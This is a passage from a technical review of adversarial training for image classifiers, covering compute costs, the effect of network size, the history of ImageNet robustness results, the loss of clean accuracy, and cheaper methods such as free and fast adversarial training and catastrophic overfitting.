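where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ now counts samples seen. The formula was within 1% of the true figure in more than 9,000 measurements. Language-model researchers use $6ND$ for ordinary training, with $D$ in tokens. The constant is so much larger here for two reasons. An iteration costs 27 forward passes instead of 3, and a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image, which comes to about 290 FLOPs per parameter in one forward pass, compared with 2 in a language model. A different resolution or type of network would change the constant.

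Now suppose that the network grows in proportion to the data, so that $N = cD$ for some constant $c$. Then

$$C \approx 7822 \, c \, D^2$$

and ten times as much data costs a hundred times as much compute. This is a realistic case, because Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws recommend growing the two at about the same rate. In the ResNet-50 example, a network that costs 1,000 times as much per image would need 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs for one ordinary pass over 1.3 billion images, and 1.3 × 10²³ with PGD-3. Ordinary training has the same quadratic growth. Adversarial training multiplies it by the same $M$ as before, but robustness gives people an additional reason to use a larger network.

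### Why robust classifiers need more capacity

Mądry and colleagues used a drawing to explain the need for larger networks. In it, a straight line separates two groups of points on a flat surface, and a square around each point covers everything an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reach. The line cuts through some of the squares, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary that bends around all of them. To represent that boundary, a network needs more capacity, which in practice usually means more weights.

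"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how network size affects adversarial training. The MNIST experiments started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, then repeatedly doubled its size. The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard ResNet with one whose layers were ten times as wide, which by the convolution formula needs about 100 times as much computation per image. Against a fixed attack, the training loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity rose. Some small networks predicted a single class after PGD training, though the same networks could classify clean images accurately after ordinary training. Larger networks also resisted transferred attacks better.

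A falling training loss shows that larger networks fit the adversarial examples better, but it isn't enough to show how robust they are on new images. The CIFAR-10 comparison also had only two network sizes.

Kurakin and colleagues had already found some evidence on ImageNet by scaling the number of filters in every layer by the same factor and training networks of different sizes. With adversarial training, robustness kept rising up to the largest networks they could train, whereas without it a medium-sized network was the most robust. At twice the normal width, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate on one-step adversarial examples as on clean images. But this is weak support, because gradient masking can defeat one-step attacks.

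Xie and Yuille provide better evidence. They trained on ImageNet with PGD-30 and tested with 2,000 attack steps, each time steering the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, from about 42%, while the same change added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, where the adversarially trained network also classified 68.7% of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than at 152 layers. These gains take a lot of compute, though, since the 338-layer network needs roughly twice as much per image as the 152-layer one.

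On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied depth and width together. Larger networks were more robust, but their shape also mattered. A network with 46 layers at 15 times the standard width beat one with 28 layers at 20 times the standard width by 0.96 points, or by 0.66 points when both had extra training data. Each network took about five hours to train. Debenedetti and colleagues later trained 320 CIFAR-10 models and found that size mattered more once they added synthetic images, while the choice of loss mattered less.

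Some of the measured benefit of larger networks may come from weak attacks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at different widths. Under an $\ell_2$ PGD attack, the network 16 times as wide appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest one. Correcting for cases where the loss was zero or had no proper gradient reduced the difference to 0.41 points. Other attacks produced smaller gaps but still tended to overestimate the wider networks' robustness. Multiplying a classifier's scores by 1,000, as in the earlier example, causes the same problem. Xie and Yuille's test is less prone to it because the attack aims at a wrong class, so its loss is large when the network is confident in the right one.

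Later work, including on ImageNet, supports Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks are more robust. The size of the gain is less certain. In the best-controlled comparisons, robustness rises by a few points for at least twice the computation.

Larger networks need more compute to process each adversarial example, but they may need fewer examples. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. The adversarial-training compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needed about four times the compute in total but roughly ten times as much per example, so it must have needed about 60% fewer examples. The training recipe varied with model size in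 these data, and nobody has shown that the exponent holds for image classifiers trained from scratch.

### Costs outside the FLOP count

Memory often limits what a laboratory can train before compute does. A backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the processor has to hold them for every image in the batch. The attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory, so ten steps need little more than one. The TRADES loss needs more because its final backward pass covers both the clean and the attacked images. Debenedetti and colleagues report that two other choices increased memory use in their own runs. Keeping a running average of the weights, a common way to improve robustness, requires storing two copies of them, and replacing the standard ReLU activation function with the smoother GELU takes about 1.5 times the memory.

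None of these costs depends on the size of the dataset, but methods that store something about every image between epochs need more storage as the dataset grows. *SORA* (2026) reports that ATAS, a one-step training method whose memory use grows with the dataset, wouldn't fit on an Nvidia RTX 4090 for TinyImageNet, a much smaller version of ImageNet. Storing one perturbation per image at 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte per value, takes about 193 gigabytes for ImageNet-1K and about 196 terabytes for 1.3 billion images. Zheng and colleagues' trick of reusing perturbations from the previous epoch is therefore harder to apply to larger datasets.

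Researchers also have to find good settings before the main run, and each trial takes $M$ times as much compute as it would in ordinary training. In their preliminary search, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the best settings changed with the dataset. They used batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million samples, but batches of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.1 for 300 million. Settings found on a small dataset to save compute may therefore fail on a large one. Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments took more than 10²² FLOPs in total, roughly ten times the compute used for their best model. Debenedetti and colleagues' 320 models, all on CIFAR-10, took over ten thousand GPU hours.

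Testing with AutoAttack adds more computation, because its Square Attack component runs all 5,000 of its queries, each a forward pass, on any image that resists it. If a ResNet-50 is robust on half of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, this attack alone takes at least 125 million forward passes, or about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is over a third of the computation for the 90 ordinary epochs. To avoid running AutoAttack during training, Debenedetti and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack on part of the test set to decide when to stop. The computation for a test depends on the network and the number of test images, so testing takes the largest share of the total in studies that compare many small models and a very small share in a single training run over a billion images.

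## How much robustness has adversarial training bought on ImageNet?

An ordinary ImageNet classifier gets almost no images right under attack at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The first attempt to train with PGD on ImageNet, in 2018, went badly, but by 2023 the best network adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K got about 60% of test images right under AutoAttack at that budget.

### Adversarial logit pairing

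In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested whether the adversarial training that had worked for Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 would also work on ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on 53 machines, each with one Nvidia P100 GPU. Each update combined gradients from 50 machines, with three more in reserve, and used 1,600 images, 32 per machine. The machines updated the weights together because updating them independently produced out-of-date gradients and poor convergence. A run took about six days, or roughly 7,600 GPU-hours.

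The budget was 16 levels, four times the usual one today, and every attack was targeted, meaning it aimed for a chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so on ImageNet it can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of dog for a very similar one, which Kannan and colleagues didn't consider a meaningful failure.

They first trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The result was 3.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training and 1.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' earlier method. They then added a penalty for giving an image and its attacked version different class scores, which are also called logits:

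$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ images, $z(x_i)$ and $z(\tilde{x}_i)$ are the lists of scores for a clean image and its attacked version, and $L$ measures how far apart the two lists are. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training was thought to teach the network only that a cat and an attacked cat belong to the same class, and the penalty was added to teach it that they are also the same picture.

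With the penalty, Inception v3 reached 27.9% accuracy under attack and about 72% on clean images. A ResNet-101 reached 30.2% under attack. But the longest attack in these tests had only 10 steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) refuted the claim within a few months in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked the ResNet that Kannan and colleagues had released, using the same perturbation budget and up to 1,000 steps. Under a targeted attack, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Even in the testing program released with the network, accuracy fell sharply when the number of steps was raised from 20 to 100.

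Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. The loss surface near an image was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps, but it still succeeded. This looks like a mild case of gradient masking, in which the training slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

In private correspondence with Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they hadn't released. The refutation therefore applies to the released network and not to the 27.9%. This is a weak defence of the 27.9%, because that figure came from a 10-step attack on a network that outsiders couldn't examine.

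To explain why the method failed, Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two departures from the min-max objective. The loss included clean images, and the training attacks were targeted. The clean images are the more likely cause, because including them sharply lowered robust accuracy in Xie and Yuille's later experiments. Targeted attacks can't be the whole explanation, because the next ImageNet result also came from training on them, and it held up.

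### Feature denoising

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) kept the budget of 16 levels but trained only on attacked images, with 30 attack steps per batch. Training ran for 110 epochs on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, with batches of 4,096 images. ResNet-101 took about 38 hours and ResNet-152 about 52, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours.

Their idea was about what an attack does inside the network. A perturbation too faint to see in the picture grows as it passes through the layers, until the internal features respond strongly in parts of the image where there is nothing relevant. Xie and colleagues added four blocks that smooth this noise away. In the best version, each position on the feature grid becomes a weighted average over all positions:

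$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the list of features at position $j$, $f$ gives more weight to positions with similar features, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the sum of the weights. Averaging can erase useful detail along with the noise, so the block passes the result through a small convolution and adds it back to the original features. Without the convolution, accuracy under a 100-step attack dropped from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the addition, training failed altogether.

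They tested with targeted attacks of up to 2,000 steps:

| ResNet-152 | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The longer attack lowered the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks by about 13 points, but accuracy fell very little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. It levelled off well above zero, which is a much better sign than the logit pairing results.

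The denoising blocks for which the paper is named added only about three points. Without them, the ResNet-152 still beat the published logit-pairing figure by almost 25 points under a 10-step attack. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and programs, but most of the improvement seems to have come from careful adversarial training with a lot of compute. In ordinary training, the blocks changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

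A larger network with denoising throughout also won the defence track of a 2018 competition. The test was black-box but broad, since an entry scored on an image only if it withstood all 48 attacks submitted by other teams, at a budget of 32 levels. The winner scored 50.6%, the runner-up 40.8%, and every other entry below 10%.

### Better architectures and recipes

Most later work uses a perturbation budget of 4/255 and untargeted attacks, so its figures aren't comparable with those from 2018. The smaller budget makes defense easier, but untargeted attacks are harder to defend against.

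In 2020, Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it that are useful reference points because later comparisons keep including them. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a clean accuracy of 64.0% and a robust accuracy of 35.0% under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same ResNet-50. It reports 68.5% and 38.1% for the wider network.

The large gains since then came from changing the network and the training recipe. Singh and colleagues focused on the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. They replaced a vision transformer's usual stem, which converts separate patches in one step, with a few small overlapping convolutions. This clearly improved clean and robust accuracy on architectures that keep the same resolution throughout, as standard vision transformers do. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design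 choices from transformers, it made little difference to robustness against the attack used in training. Starting from a well-trained ordinary network, varying the training images more heavily and training for longer also made the networks more robust.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained versions of ResNet, ConvNeXt and two families of transformers. For adversarial training, they used three-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a step size of two thirds of that budget. They chose three steps to save time, but the training still took too much computation for them to apply it to every architecture.

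Their recipe drew on methods already common in ordinary training:

- mixup, which blends two images and their labels
- RandAugment, which applies random changes such as shearing or altered contrast
- label smoothing, which asks for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class
- weight decay, which discourages large weights
- a running average of the weights

Most of these limit overfitting, which Liu and colleagues call a severe problem in adversarial training. They also found that networks with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21K were better starting points than random weights and sped up the adversarial phase. A network that starts this way has been trained on more than ImageNet-1K, even if its adversarial training used only ImageNet-1K.

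The best architecture was Swin, a transformer that progressively merges neighbouring image patches. RobustBench lists the largest version, Swin-L, at 59.6% robust accuracy and 78.9% clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues put Swin's robust accuracy above 60%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that their published accuracies come from a sample of 1,000 test images. If so, a figure near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference is too small to matter.

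Sources disagree on how long this training took. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives 300 epochs for Swin-L, while *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) gives 100 for the Swin recipe. Either way, it took far fewer forward and backward passes per training image than feature denoising. By the K + 1 rule, PGD-3 takes 400 passes for 100 epochs and 1,200 for 300, while feature denoising, with 110 epochs and 30 attack steps, takes 3,410. The smaller perturbation budget helps because it lets a short attack get closer to the worst case.

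Swin-L has 187 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 24 million, so some of the 25-point gap between them comes from size rather than the training recipe or architecture. Work that keeps the ResNet-50 shows how hard it is to improve robustness without changing the network. Wang and colleagues trained two copies side by side, one on clean images and one on three-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255, and kept a running average of their weights as the final model. Every few epochs they copied the averaged weights back into both, so that each copy could specialise without drifting too far from the other.

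This ResNet-50 reached 65.5% clean accuracy and 35.9% robust accuracy, gains of 1.5 and 0.9 points over standard adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, where a figure near 35% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the robustness gain could be partly luck. The comparison would be somewhat more precise if both networks were tested on the same images. The method also adds an ordinary training pass to the adversarial one, which raises the number of forward and backward passes per image in each epoch from four to five.

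### How large is the gain?

Ordinary networks have little robustness to adversarial attacks. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) reports results for a repeated version of FGSM on a ResNet-18 and a small Swin, each tested on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. With a budget of one level, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of the ResNet's images and 93.7% of the Swin's. With four levels, it succeeded on every image for both networks.

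*VanillaBench* covers 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. The best at this budget is a Swin-L with a method called MeanSparse, which has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy. After a network is trained, MeanSparse suppresses small variations in its features, so the last few points of robust accuracy didn't come from more adversarial training. Training on much larger datasets has produced even higher figures.

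Another useful measure is the share of the images a network gets right that it still gets right under attack. This equals robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, because an image that the network gets wrong without an attack can't count as robust.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Salman (2020) | 64.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% |
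| Wide ResNet-50, Salman (2020) | 68.5% | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Swin-L (2023) | 78.9% | 59.6% | 75.5% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, Generalist (2025) | 65.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50, Generalist (2025) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 57.5% |

Robust accuracy can rise because a model classifies more clean images correctly, or because a larger share of those images stay correct under attack, which the last column shows. The 2025 ResNet-50 classifies more clean images correctly, but almost the same share stay correct under attack as in 2020. With Swin-L, that share rose from just over half to about three quarters.

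Compared with no defence, the gain is large rather than modest. Accuracy under attack rises from roughly zero to 62%, and the best network loses only about a fifth of its correct answers to an attack that makes an ordinary network lose all of its correct answers. Out of every 1,000 images, this network gets 212 wrong with no attacker present and another 167 wrong under attack, so it is a little unfair to describe the result only as four images in ten failing under attack.

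As protection against a determined attacker, though, "modest" is about right. A change of four levels, which few people would notice, still makes the network misclassify one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. If an attacker can choose among ten correctly classified images picked at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 91%. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true chance is at least that high.

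The RobustBench leaderboard also shows little sign of recent change. According to *VanillaBench* (July 2026), its newest model dated from 2024. A few networks and their variants also hold a large share of the top places. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* found that seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 were the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, their smaller versions, or models that started from their weights.

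### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. Liu and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of the same architectures with both kinds of training:

| Architecture | Ordinary | Adversarial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | −9.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | −6.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | −5.8 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 70.1% | −11.4 |
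| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | −7.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | −6.2 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | −4.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | −2.4 |

Within each family, deeper or larger versions lose less accuracy, which fits the argument that robust classifiers need more capacity. The exception is the wide ResNet-50, which loses more than the standard ResNet-50. Its ordinarily trained version is unusually accurate, so the larger loss may be due as much to a better recipe for ordinary training as to a worse robust network.

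The same caution applies to the transformers. ViT-B seems to lose only 2.4 points, but its baseline of 75.8% is poor for that architecture. Without adversarial training, it reaches 83.6% after self-supervised pre-training, in which it learns to fill in hidden parts of images, and 84.6% after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. Compared with those results, the loss is 10 or 11 points. An architecture's ordinary accuracy depends on how it is trained, so a weak baseline can hide most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

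The closest match to Swin-L in size is ConvNeXt-L, which has 189 million parameters. ConvNeXt-L scores 84.3% after ordinary training on ImageNet-1K and 86.6% with ImageNet-21K pre-training, so Swin-L's 78.9% is about 5 to 8 points below an ordinarily trained network of similar size.

*VanillaBench* finds a similar loss of accuracy across its 30 models. They score 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same architecture, and individual results range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. For several architectures, the benchmark uses the accuracy of PyTorch's original weights instead of the newer ones trained with an improved recipe. This probably understates the loss for a practitioner choosing between two up-to-date models.

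The average clean accuracy of robust models in *VanillaBench* rose from 62.6% for models from 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same years, so the gap between the average robust model and the best ordinary one fell from 25 points to under 14. The gap narrowed partly because robustness researchers moved from ResNets to newer architectures.

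The standard test set is also an easy test of clean accuracy, because its photographs resemble the training images. Liu and colleagues tested the same networks on several other image collections. The robust ConvNeXt-L was more accurate than the ordinary version on art and cartoons (59.4% against 53.5%) and on sketches (45.1% against 40.1%). But it was much less accurate on objects in unusual positions and settings (17.7% against 27.1%), and on natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them (14.1% against 41.3%).

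Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to networks relying more on shape after adversarial training. That would help with drawings, which keep an object's outline but lose its texture. But it evidently doesn't make up for what the network loses on difficult photographs, which is a reason to doubt that adversarial training makes a classifier more reliable in general.

### Attacks under other limits

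All of these networks were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested theirs against $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, the ResNet-50 with standard $\ell_\infty$ training classified 57.3% of images correctly, only 6.7 points below its clean accuracy.

The apparently near-complete protection is against an $\ell_2$ budget that is tiny for an image of this size. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, the budget allows each to change by about a sixth of a level. Changing every value by four levels, the most the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, gives a Euclidean length of about 6.1, 24 times the $\ell_2$ budget. Any $\ell_2$ change spread evenly over at least 256 values also stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so the network has already trained against changes of that kind.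 Only attacks that concentrate on fewer values fall outside its training, such as one that changes 16 values by 16 levels each.

Wang and colleagues gained little robustness by adding $\ell_2$ attacks to training. Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack rose to 59.0%, but accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack stayed at 35.9%.

Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that a larger $\ell_2$ budget would be a harder test. The budget there was 128/255, enough to change each pixel value by about 2.3 levels if spread evenly. A ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 84.3% accuracy on clean images to 57.0% under $\ell_2$ attack, a loss of 27 points. Training on both kinds of attack with their method raised accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack to 65.1%. The small loss on ImageNet therefore doesn't show general robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks, because it was measured at only one weak budget.

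Training with a limit of four levels per value does not directly expose a network to the drastic changes to a few pixels that an $\ell_1$ attack can make. How much the training still protects against such attacks depends heavily on the architecture. Singh and colleagues trained three architectures against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only, with and without the convolutional stem, and the stem greatly improved robustness to both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks in all three. The improvement was just as clear on ConvNeXt, even though the stem had barely changed its robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Two networks with nearly equal scores on the leaderboard can therefore differ widely in their robustness to other kinds of attack.

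## Can the cost be cut without losing the robustness?

To make adversarial training cheaper, a method has to leave out some of the attack steps. Free and fast adversarial training still attack every image but spend fewer passes on each attack, which lowers the multiplier $M$. Adversarial fine-tuning, delayed attacks and selective attacks keep the expensive attack and use it on fewer images. If a share $q$ of the images processed in training gets the full attack, the average multiplier is roughly

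$$1 + q\,(M - 1)$$

Under the K + 1 rule, adversarial training with PGD-10 takes 11 times as much compute as ordinary training ($M$ = 11). Attacking only a quarter of the images lowers this to 3.5 times.

### Free adversarial training

To get the weight gradients, ordinary training already runs a backward pass from the output down to the first layer. Continuing to the pixels takes little extra work and gives the gradient that an attack needs. Shafahi and colleagues based free adversarial training on this. After each backward pass, the method updates the weights and the perturbation together:

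$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate and both gradients come from the weights before the update. The attack is therefore always one weight update out of date, which should matter little, since attacks lose their strength only slowly.

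One pass gives only one attack step, so training replays each batch $m$ times in a row. Each replay updates both the perturbation and the weights. The method divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, even though that perturbation was computed for different images.

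On CIFAR-10, with $m = 8$ and a perturbation budget of 8/255, training this way took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, slightly above the 45.5% for PGD-7.

Replaying has a price, because the network works on the same few images several times before it sees any others. The ImageNet runs used batches of 256 images for 1,000 classes, so a typical batch has no example of about 77% of the classes. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the network starts to forget absent classes when $m$ is large. The best value was 8 on CIFAR-10 but only 4 on ImageNet, as their ResNet-50 results under a 100-step attack show:

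| Replays m | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% | 68.1% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 60.2% | 31.8% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% | 56.0% | 30.3% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 52.2% | 28.6% |

Each run took about two days on one workstation with four Nvidia P100 GPUs. Kannan and colleagues had needed 53 of the same GPUs for six days.

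The paper's abstract reports 40% accuracy under PGD without specifying a budget. The budget must be 2/255, since no freely trained ResNet-50 got above 33% at 4/255, and the figure matches the run with $m = 8$. The project page that Shafahi and colleagues dated 8 March 2019, before the paper appeared, reports 36% without specifying a budget or a network. Two later results are close to that figure: the ResNet-50 with $m = 2$ at 2/255, and a ResNet-152 at 4/255, with 36.0%. But the ResNet-152 takes 2.4 times as long to train as a ResNet-50, which doesn't fit the two days stated on the page. The 36% may also come from an early run left out of the paper. Whatever its source, the difference between the two headline numbers doesn't measure an improvement from one version to the next.

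Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with PGD-2 at 4/255. PGD-2 took 3.46 times as long as free training, but reached 36.3% robust accuracy instead of 31.8%, and 64.1% clean accuracy instead of 60.2%. A bigger network can make up most of the difference. A ResNet-152 trained with the free method nearly matched the PGD-2 ResNet-50 on both measures and still took less time to train.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a badly chosen $m$ can severely lower clean accuracy, so finding a good one may take several runs, which uses up part of the saving.

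Replaying can also leave much of a very large dataset unseen when compute is limited. The ImageNet run with $m = 4$ used as many passes through the network as 92 ordinary epochs but went through the images only 23 times, which is still plenty. If a run had only enough compute for one ordinary epoch over 1.3 billion images, setting $m = 4$ would mean it saw only 325 million of them.

### Fast adversarial training

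Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, asked why free training produces networks that resist PGD when plain FGSM training doesn't. Both take steps of the full budget. The difference they noticed was the starting point: FGSM starts from the clean image, while free training starts from an old perturbation. A perturbation made for other pictures has no obvious advantage over a random one, so they tried a random one:

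$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \operatorname{clip}\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),\, y)\big),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\Big)$$

The network then trains on $x + \delta$ in a separate pass. This gives a multiplier of 2 under the K + 1 rule, so each iteration takes about twice as much compute as in free training.

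Both the start and the step size $\alpha$ turned out to matter a great deal. These are CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, under a 50-step attack with ten restarts:

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
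| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Many earlier results with one-step training were misleading, so it is important to check for gradient masking. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ruled it out for small networks by computing robust accuracy exactly with a formal verification program. At a budget of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. Such verification takes too long for networks trained on larger datasets.

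For ImageNet they used a step of 1.25ε and added several tricks from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. The learning rate rose and fell over a short run of 15 epochs, and much of the arithmetic used half-precision numbers. Training began with images resized to 160 pixels and moved on to larger ones, an idea that later billion-image runs took further by pre-training at low resolution with weak attacks. The comparison with free training ran on the same machine, with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and ResNet-50:

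| Budget | Method | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Fast | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Fast | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Fast training kept nearly all the robustness, but clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points at the smaller budget and 5 at the larger one.

These times slightly overstate the method's saving, because free training ran without half-precision arithmetic. With it, free training takes 38.8 hours, and the saving shrinks from 4.3 times to 3.2. Nearly all of the remaining saving comes from the shorter run. The method makes 30 passes per image, two in each of 15 epochs, against 92 for free training. When Wong and colleagues ran free training on the same short schedule with the same compute, it reached at most 27.8% at 4/255, though they warned that they hadn't tuned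 the schedule for it.

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' program took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. But PGD-7 with the new tricks and the smaller network reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The one-step attack therefore made training less than three times faster, while the other changes made it nearly 300 times faster. Given 69 minutes, PGD-7 reached 50.7%, about 4.6 points above the best one-step result. Wong and colleagues describe their method as "as effective as PGD", which is true when it is compared with Mądry and colleagues' original figure but not with PGD training that uses an equally modern recipe.

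### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows of zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, then loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed this in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, would have mistaken the failure for an improvement.

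FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with what they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted region, and near 0 if the gradient at the image gives no information about the gradient elsewhere. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so one step was finding almost the worst case. At the collapse, gradient alignment fell dramatically. The loss had become so curved around each image that FGSM picked harmless perturbations, the same gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found in one-step training.

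The same failure occurs in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so overfitting in a very large network isn't the whole explanation. Even one filter can make the loss highly non-linear near an image.

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations, but variety evidently isn't the cause. Plain FGSM does lack variety, since it changes every pixel value by exactly the full budget, and a network trained on it may be robust only to changes of that size. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the variety from PGD-10 by pushing every pixel change out to the full budget, the network still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10.

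Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation smaller. Part of each step cancels part of the random start, and clipping removes some of the rest. For an image with $d$ pixel values, they prove that the average Euclidean length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

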